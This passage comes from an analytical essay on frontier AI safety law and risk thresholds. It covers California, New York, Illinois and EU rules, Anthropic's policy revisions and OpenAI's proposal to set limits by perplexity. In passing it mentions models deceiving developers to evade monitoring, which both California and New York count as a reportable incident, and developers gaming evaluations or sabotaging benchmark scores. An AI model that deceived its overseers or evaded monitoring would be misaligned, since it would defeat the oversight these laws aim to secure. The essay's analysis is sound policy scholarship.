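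The bill would also have required developers to write a safety protocol, but a developer could have followed its protocol and still breached the duty. In deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk.

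Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. Its recommendations led to SB 53, which a California State Assembly committee described as "much narrower than its predecessor" and focused on transparency.

New York made a similar change. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the 2025 version, banned a large developer from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. According to the National Law Review, critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

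An amendment removed both the ban and a requirement for an annual independent audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole 2025 article and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

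The new article sets one condition for deployment. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement giving its owners, addresses and contacts, and paid its share of the regulator's costs. An unreasonable risk does not make a deployment unlawful under the Act.

### Publishing a framework and following it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

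The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and applies safeguards. It must also describe how the developer reviews both when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the Act does not set the thresholds, require them to be measurable, or require the developer to hold back a model that crosses one.

The Act also does not ensure that the criteria stay fixed. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The company in the earlier example would release a model only if it solved fewer than 30 of 100 hacking tasks. If its next model solved 35, the company could raise the limit to 40, release the model and publish the change four weeks later. A court might hold that the published limit still applied on the day of the release, but the Act contains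 no such rule. The company would have to summarise its risk assessments and their results by the day of the release, so a reader might notice the higher score before the new limit was published.

SB 53 does apply a test of reasonableness to developers' statements. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The Act exempts statements made "in good faith" that were also "reasonable under the circumstances". This is a hybrid test, like the one the House of Lords applied in *Ashley* to the police officer's mistaken belief.

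The officer in the earlier example honestly believed that her model had passed, but she had not opened the logs showing that 15 test runs had crashed. If she publishes a false statement that the tests showed little risk, her honesty will not protect the company, because a reasonable officer would have checked the logs. Releasing the model, however, is a breach only if the framework required someone to check them. The Act therefore requires reasonable care in describing a catastrophic risk but not in deciding to take it. A developer could accurately report a serious risk and still release the model if its framework allowed it.

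The legislature seems to have relied on publicity to discourage such a release. It stated in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it did not make this a duty.

New York's final law is very similar to California's and has the same exception for honest and reasonable statements. New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires it to describe only how the developer approaches each one.

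The two laws differ more on escalation to the authorities. Both require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if nobody is hurt. California gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident. New York gives it 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has happened or from when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A New York developer therefore cannot delay its report by declining to conclude that an incident has happened when the facts it knows reasonably support that conclusion.

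The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general brings the case in both states. The delay in the earlier Hand formula example cost $20 million. If a company's framework required that delay and the company cared only about the fine, it would release the model and pay the fine.

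It may also be hard to show that a developer has broken its framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development.

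These scores involve judgement, and they measure published commitments, not what the companies do. Some companies have since revised their frameworks. But the vagueness matters under a law like SB 53, because it is hard to prove that a company failed to do what was "appropriate". Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under the Act. The Act may even encourage vagueness, since a company that makes precise commitments is easier to fine.

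### Europe's criteria for acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

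The code's safety and security chapter requires a signatory to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The signatory can use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. It must then explain how the tiers or criteria determine whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. It may develop, release or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must first take further measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

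The code goes further than SB 53 because the assessment's result determines whether the release may happen. The signatory still chooses the criteria and applies them itself, but it must fix them in advance. The tiers and safety margin must also be appropriate, and the signatory's opinion on that is not final, so the code in effect holds it to an objective standard.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also require safeguards, but only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, so it too must be able to support its grounds for acting. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined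 up to €1.2 billion, which could easily exceed the cost of a delay.

### Audits as evidence of care

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The Act requires an annual third-party audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and the maximum fines are the same as in New York.

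The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the part of the law that deals with safety frameworks, and reports the findings (DLA Piper, 2026). An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would have given the auditor access to unredacted documents and barred the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer could have paid for the audit, but not on terms that depended on the result. The auditor would have had to assess the developer's internal controls and explain any material departure from the requirements.

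In an audit like this, the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework, so the audit would be more likely to reveal that the company had skipped a required test than that the framework required the wrong test.

California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, provides for a different kind of outside check. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set out how auditors can become designated "independent verification organizations", which must have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law does not require any developer to use these organizations. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

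An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers much more protection. According to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, if somebody sued over harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, the law would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. BillTrack50, summarising what appears to be the same proposal, calls the presumption "rebuttable", meaning that the injured person could have tried to disprove it, though this would have been difficult without access to the company's tests.

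The final statute contains no such presumption. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's adherence to one of the standards identified under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet one of those standards does not by itself make a developer liable. SB 1047 would have treated a developer's safety protocol in much the same way.

An audit's weight will depend on what the auditor examined. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. State law requires a large developer to follow its own framework. An audit of that duty is good evidence of whether the developer did so, but it is evidence of reasonable care only to the extent that a careful developer would have made the same commitments.

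### When developers write the custom

Companies could answer that their promises match those of the rest of the industry. Judge Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, the 1932 case about tugs without working radios. A receiver cost little, and the weather broadcasts would have led a prudent captain to shelter from the storm. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages".

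Hand's decision on the facts was less bold than that sentence suggests. Some tugs carried radios, so there was no settled custom of doing without them. He thought it enough to say that the owners who considered radios necessary were right and the others were too slack.

AI frameworks vary in a similar way. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For many precautions, at least one developer has already promised more than most of its competitors. An injured person could use that promise to show that the precaution was feasible. To show negligence, they would also have to show that the precaution was worth its cost, because some of the promised precautions cost far more than a radio and may reduce the risk by less.

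AI developers write down their practices and the law then refers to them, whereas the practice of the owners in *The T.J. Hooper* was only a habit. California and New York both require a framework to address how the developer incorporates industry-consensus "best practices". If the few leading companies all dropped an expensive test, each could truthfully report that it was following the consensus. Stelling and colleagues also warn that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry.

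Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could find all of these companies negligent, and the new statutes do not change that. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both provide that their duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. American courts also generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care. But no one can bring a negligence claim until the model has injured someone.

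### One release under each law

Suppose a company's published framework allows it to release a model that solves fewer than 30 of 100 hacking tasks without outside tools. A new model solves 24. Two testers, on their own initiative, give the model a hacking toolkit that any criminal could download for free, and it solves 41. The framework has no rule about such extra results. The company follows the framework exactly and releases the model. In its report, the company gives the score of 24 and states that the model is below its limit for dangerous hacking ability, but doesn't mention the 41. A careful outsider would have held the model back until the company had improved its safeguards and repeated the test with the toolkit. No one has been harmed yet.

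| Law or code | Is the release a breach? |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably, if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Probably, on the same condition |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | No, but the report may be misleading |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, and an auditor could report full compliance |
| EU code of practice | Quite possibly, because the criteria were inadequate |
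| SB 813 | No, as it sets no rule for releases |
| Negligence law | Nobody can claim yet, but victims of a later attack might succeed |

Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, the company's main problem is that its report, though true in every sentence, would probably lead a reader to conclude that the model was not a dangerous hacker. If the officers knew about the 41, they would find it hard to argue that leaving it out was reasonable. If the testers never told them, the omission's reasonableness depends on whether reasonable officers would have found out. The company could have avoided this problem by adding a sentence about the 41, and it could still have released the model.

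The EU code would be harder to satisfy. It calls for company tests that draw out what a person misusing the model could achieve, and a test without free tools does not do that. The Commission could therefore object to the framework even if the company had followed it, and could act before an attack took place.

If the framework had instead required a senior review whenever any credible test gave a score above 30, the same release would have breached SB 53. The better framework would have left the company worse off legally, but it would also have made the company's staff more likely to stop the release.

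### Flexibility and fair notice

The toolkit example supports a flexible standard such as reasonable care. No rule covered extra test results, but a reasonable developer would have seen that a score of 41 mattered. Legislators cannot list in advance all the evidence that might matter, especially for models that do not exist yet. A precise rule can also miss its purpose. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations would do so if a model slightly below it proved more dangerous than one slightly above it.

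The objection to a flexible standard is that a developer cannot tell what it requires until a court has decided. In the earlier Hand formula example, the duty to delay depended on whether the chance of disaster was above 0.4%, and competent assessors disagreed about whether it was. It seems unfair to fine a company for choosing the wrong side, particularly as the judges would know how the release had turned out. Chief Justice Tindal's reply in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, that juries manage to apply such tests, is less reassuring here, because jurors know less about hacking evaluations than about the fire risk of a haystack, which was the issue in that case.

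From 2027, a California state department must recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine who the Act covers. It must consider whether a developer could know before training or deploying a model that the Act would apply, and whether outsiders could verify this. The Act is fairly precise about which companies it covers, but largely leaves those companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

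The objection is strongest against large fines for past decisions. It is weaker against an order to delay a release, since the company learns from the order what it must do before it faces any penalty. It is also weaker because negligence law already requires reasonable care, and the new statutes leave that law in place. Developers were still uncertain about how careful they had to be after New York dropped its ban on unreasonable releases, because people injured by a model can still argue in court about what was reasonable. The state also lost a rule that would have made such a release unlawful before anyone was hurt.

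A legislature can reduce the uncertainty while keeping the standard by listing what courts should consider, as SB 1047 did, or by offering an approved way to comply, as the EU does with its code. Court decisions could eventually supply more detail. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties under SB 53 since January 2026, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers since August. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, so as of December 2026 neither state could have brought a case to help clarify its law.

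## Criteria fixed before testing

The EU's code makes developers fix their criteria for acceptable risk in advance, while SB 53 lets them change the criteria as they go. The argument for fixing them has four premises:

1. A developer usually gains from releasing a model.
2. People tend to read ambiguous evidence in the way that suits their interests.
3. A criterion written before the evidence comes in leaves them less room to do so.
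4. The criterion tracks the danger, so a model that passes is probably safe enough.

If the last premise fails, the criterion still binds the company, but it may bind it to the wrong decision.

### Interest and ambiguous evidence

Developers usually gain from a release, because a delay costs them revenue immediately and the harm may never happen. But a disaster could ruin a company, and a company can also win publicity by announcing that its model is too dangerous to release.

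The claim about ambiguous evidence has good experimental support. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and had them bargain over a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. 28% of the pairs failed to settle when the students learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Students who learned their roles afterwards also made much closer guesses about what a judge would award. The bias seems to enter while people are reading the evidence.

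A company's officer already knows which company employs her when she reads the test results. Setting the limit before she has the results is the nearest substitute for not knowing. In the earlier example, the officer knew in March that she would like to release the model, but not what limit would allow it.

Fixing the criterion before testing prevents a company from adjusting it to the result, but this is weaker protection than it looks because developers can often forecast a model's score. If the officer already expected about 25 solved tasks in March, she chose her limit of 30 with a likely result in mind. A company with an interest in the outcome can also write a lenient criterion from the start.

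### What preregistration achieves

Scientists face a similar temptation, and some deal with it by preregistering their studies, recording their hypotheses and methods of analysis before they collect data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated how often researchers would find an effect where none existed. The rate, conventionally 5%, rose to 61% when researchers had four options that can each look sensible on their own: choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants after a first look at the results, deciding whether to adjust for sex, and dropping one of three experimental conditions.

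An evaluator who doesn't fix the criteria before testing can choose which results to rely on. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of scoring below the limit on any one hacking test, and the tests err independently. A company that named its test in advance would wrongly clear the model 10% of the time. A company that ran five tests and then relied on whichever result it found most convincing could clear it up to 41% of the time. Real tests tend to share their errors, so the difference would be smaller, but choosing the result afterwards would still favour release.

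Evidence from medicine suggests that preregistration matters. Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) covers 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care had also improved by then, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

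Somebody also has to check published results against the registered plans. For *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosure. Editors could read the plans, but apparently few had compared them with the papers.

Researchers who preregister a study can still report a surprise, provided they say they had not planned the analysis. A release criterion could work the same way. In the earlier example, a model solved 24 hacking tasks in the official test and 41 when two testers gave it a free toolkit. A criterion fixed beforehand stops the company from replacing a bad official score with a better one, but it need not require the company to ignore the second result.

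### The cost of deciding in advance

Lawyers have long argued over how much the law should settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. The first is a rule because it settles what is permitted before anyone drives, while the second is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use because everyone who wants to obey it, and every court that applies it, must work out the answer again. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often in similar forms, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

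Suppose a precise test of hacking ability would cost a company $3 million to develop and $100,000 per use, while a panel of experts would cost $600,000 per model. The test would be cheaper overall only if the company used it on more than six models. If it went out of date after three, the panel would be cheaper. Release decisions don't fit neatly into either of Kaplow's two types, because developers update their models often but each generation may be able to do things that no earlier test covered.

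Kaplow also points out that a rule need not be simple. People who call rules crude are often objecting only to simple ones. A company could require that a model solve fewer than 30 tasks without tools and fewer than 30 with any free toolkit, counting the best of ten attempts. This rule would have caught the model in the toolkit example.

His comparison is mainly about cost, but a rule may be worth having even if it costs more when the company giving an answer also benefits from it.

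### Risk, capability and test scores

Whether a criterion tracks the danger depends on what it measures. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, and a risk threshold by how much risk is too much. For instance, a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that risk thresholds are better in principle, because risk is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably.

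A capability threshold is right only for the conditions assumed when it was set. Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1% yearly chance that criminals use its model to cause a $5 billion loss. Its experts estimate that an unprotected model reaches this level when it can solve 30 of 100 hacking tasks, so the company sets its limit there. If it then adds a filter that stops nine attackers in ten, the chance falls to about 0.01%, and the limit is stricter than it needs to be. If instead banks and hospitals neglect their defences, a model that solves 30 tasks might pose a 0.3% chance of such a loss, and the limit would be too lax.

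A risk threshold adjusts to such changes, but someone has to estimate the risk. The five competent assessors in the earlier example gave estimates from 0.1% to 4%, so a company could meet or fail a limit anywhere in that range by choosing whom to believe. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators would have more legitimacy than companies in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

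This recommendation seems sound, provided the company publishes how it derived the capability threshold. Otherwise, nobody outside the company can tell when changed conditions have made the threshold too lax.

A company cannot observe a capability directly, so it infers the capability from test scores. Under Anthropic's policy, much can depend on that inference.

### A threshold or a warning line

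The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set a threshold for autonomy, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model that succeeded at 50% of a list of tasks counted as showing early signs of this ability, and Anthropic would then have to apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

It has been disputed whether 50% was the threshold itself or only a warning line before it. The policy defined the early signs by the score, which suggests that the score was the threshold. But Anthropic also wanted its tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous. A model at the warning line was meant to need about six times as much effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the training method, to become dangerous. Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase, so the next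 test would come before this margin ran out. If 50% was only the warning line, a model could reach it and still be harmless.

In 2024 Anthropic replaced the autonomy threshold with a "checkpoint", which would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation, and which it contrasted with "triggering higher safety standards automatically". This contrast makes it fairly clear that the original score was meant to trigger those standards automatically. The score could therefore bind the company even if it was only a warning sign of danger.

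The dispute matters most when a company changes its tests, because replacing the tasks moves a threshold that is defined by a score. If the score is only evidence of a capability, better tasks measure that capability better.

Anthropic replaced its original autonomy tasks, which it had described as placeholders, with ones it thought were a stronger test. On one reading, it should have updated the policy as well. In October 2024 it disclosed this among four shortfalls in its first year under the policy. It had also finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and said the delay had given its teams time to improve them.

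The other two shortfalls concerned the quality of the evidence. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out a model's full ability. One missing technique was to let the model make several attempts and take the best. A model that solves a task on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten, so leaving this technique out can make a capable model look weak. And in one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not confidently predict that buffer.

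Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than a minimal risk. That judgement is easy to accept for the three-day delay but harder to check for the elicitation. The disclosures also count in favour of written requirements, because without a deadline, a task list and a number for the buffer, Anthropic would have had little to disclose.

In response, Anthropic promised to track gaps in elicitation, but it also doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It said it had learned that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better.

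### The argument over version 2

The second version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on October 15, 2024, replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also removed some numbers, such as the 1% of computing power that testers were to use for elicitation. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, called the update a step backwards because Anthropic had moved from precise thresholds and measures to more qualitative descriptions. Critics complained that the policy now predefined almost nothing. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below.

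Anthropic replied that predefined tests may miss new risks, or may trigger the safeguards long before a model is dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. The thresholds remained in writing, as descriptions of what a model could do.

The reply is convincing about tests written years ahead, but it contains no reason why a company could not choose its tests a week before running them. Scientists preregister one study at a time, and Anthropic could likewise have let its evaluators choose the best current tests for each new model and record the tests, elicitation methods and pass marks before seeing any results. The tests would then have been up to date, and the company could not have adjusted the pass mark to fit the score.

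### Why the levels proved ambiguous

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026 and credited the earlier versions with some success (Anthropic, 2026). The ASL-3 standard, written in advance, had given staff a definite target, and they had developed more accurate classifiers to meet it. Anthropic had activated those safeguards in May 2025. But it had also found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

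Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either.

This can happen even with a reasonably good test. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models pass a quick biology test, and so do 90% of harmless ones. If an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, a fail lowers that to about 2%, while a pass raises it only to about 22%. The test is useful while some models still fail it, but once they all pass, the evaluator learns almost nothing from it and the company needs a harder test.

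Harder tests take time. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and a more powerful model is available by the time such a study ends. Research ability was also hard to judge. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

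A sceptic could answer that a company approaching its own threshold has a motive to call the threshold unclear. Anthropic says it applied the relevant safeguards in doubtful cases, which is some evidence against this. The suspicion has more force at the higher levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because of ambiguity, but also because it thought one company might be unable to provide the safeguards those levels required. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A company that cannot do what a threshold requires has a motive to loosen it, however clear the evidence is. Anthropic was at least open about this, and said it preferred to restructure the policy before it reached those levels.

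### Twice the rate of progress

The threshold for AI research changed more often than most:

| Version | Threshold for autonomy or AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Success at 50% of a list of autonomy tasks |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomy becomes a checkpoint, with a new threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
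| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling must be in overall AI progress, not in researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes |

Version 3.4 looks precise because doubled progress is one way to meet the threshold. In Anthropic's example, the normal ninefold yearly gain comes from threefold growth in computing power and algorithms that become three times as efficient. Doubled progress would be an 81-fold yearly gain, because these gains multiply. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

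Whether a company has reached the doubling threshold depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose it measures a 100-fold scale-up in a year. If the normal rate is 9-fold a year, progress was 2.1 times as fast as usual and the company has reached the threshold. If the normal rate is 12-fold, progress was about 1.85 times as fast and the company has not reached it.

To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress must be double each of two baseline rates. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI in research, which nobody can observe once AI is helping. The second is the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. That rate is on record, but someone has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. If Anthropic puts that date late, the baseline may include years when AI had already sped up progress, and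 the threshold becomes harder to reach.

It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling. If an 81-fold gain came from 27 times the computing power and the usual threefold gain in efficiency, the company has mostly bought more chips. If it came from the usual threefold growth in computing power and a 27-fold gain in efficiency, that would point much more towards automated research, although the company might also have hired many more researchers. If each factor grew ninefold, the extra computing power explains half of the acceleration, and the company has to judge whether AI explains enough of the rest.

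A company might never be able to prove that AI caused the change, because it has no second copy of itself that did the same research without AI. Requiring only that AI's role be "plausible" makes the threshold easier to cross and so favours caution. But the policy also requires a forecast that the trend, if it continued, would be likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The July change dealt with a case the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain per year without AI, but AI has kept it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, reasoning that the trend may continue if the slowdown from other causes keeps offsetting the help from AI.

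That makes sense if the danger is that progress accelerates out of control, but less sense if the danger is that a company depends on models it cannot fully trust, because the company in this example gets half of its progress from them. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covers some of that second danger.

The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic probably had a good idea of how its models compared with the threshold when it revised the criterion. The change took effect on July 8, and the August risk report assessed the models as they stood a week later. However, Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November under the revised wording.

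### A limit based on perplexity

Many of these difficulties arise because Anthropic's criterion depends on what caused the progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure that does not depend on the cause. He argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

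Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

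log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code that it has kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means they typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and 40% respectively. OpenAI's models began to solve long-open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47%.

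Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%, but admits he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He considers this urgent because AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*.

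As a criterion, perplexity has the advantage of summarising a model's general ability to predict, so developers do not need to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. It also avoids the question of whether people or machines did the research. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to track and to build limits around.

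The measure's largest gap is that it describes only the base model, which comes out of the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further and teach it to reason at length before answering. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself lists this among the measure's problems, since such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. thezvi notes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-4.5 scored better than either. A limit set in 2023 at a score slightly better than GPT-4's might therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable GPT-5.2.

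Comparisons between companies are also difficult. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 1,000 for each. If one model divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, the first scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.625, which appears to be far past Pachocki's window.

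Dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens solves this problem, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested doing so. Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample, with permission and using the same method of splitting text, and reported 0.819. Other companies would need access to a common sample that none of them had trained on, and a sample of one company's code may not represent everything that matters.

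Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, though it must be above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor on OpenAI's sample is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removes 13%. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so a limit that leaves a comfortable margin if the floor is 0.30 might leave very little if it is 0.60.

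An average also hides rare failures. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves, for a wide class of language models, that a confident model will have inputs that it probably gets wrong, and that these errors have a negligible effect on its perplexity. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in a million, and this happens once in a million tokens, its log-perplexity rises by only about 0.00001. Missing such a failure hardly matters for tracking general progress, but it would matter a great deal if someone took a score within the limit as evidence that the model behaves safely.

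A company might also try to get round the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it would be easy to make a model's perplexity worse while barely reducing the abilities its developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could sabotage its score on a known dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game. This problem is new, because nobody had a reason to make the number look worse while OpenAI used the measure only to track its own progress.

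PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date. Several OpenAI employees replied to critics that they were not yet making a specific proposal. Choosing the number would be hard, since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Choosing the milestone may be harder, because a company can measure whether it has reached 0.70 but must again judge whether its monitoring methods are good enough to go further. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

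## Stricter safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out

A test for a dangerous ability can show that a model has the ability, show that it lacks it, or leave the question open, even when the score is below a written limit. In the earlier example, a model solved 24 of 100 hacking tasks and the company's limit was 30. If those tasks are a random sample of the jobs a criminal might want done, the model's true success rate could be from about 17% to 33%. The company's rule determines whether the officer may release the model, but the true rate could still be above the limit.

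A policy therefore needs a default for unclear results. It can treat the model as dangerous until someone shows it is not, or as safe until someone shows it is dangerous. Without a default, the company's officers will decide case by case, usually when a release date is close.

The *System Card* (2025) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes two kinds of test. A rule-out test sets a fairly low bar, so a model that falls below it very probably lacks the dangerous ability. A model that reaches the high bar of a rule-in test very probably has the ability, but these tests are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people. Many models will score above the rule-out bar but below the rule-in bar.

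### A trial that left both claims standing

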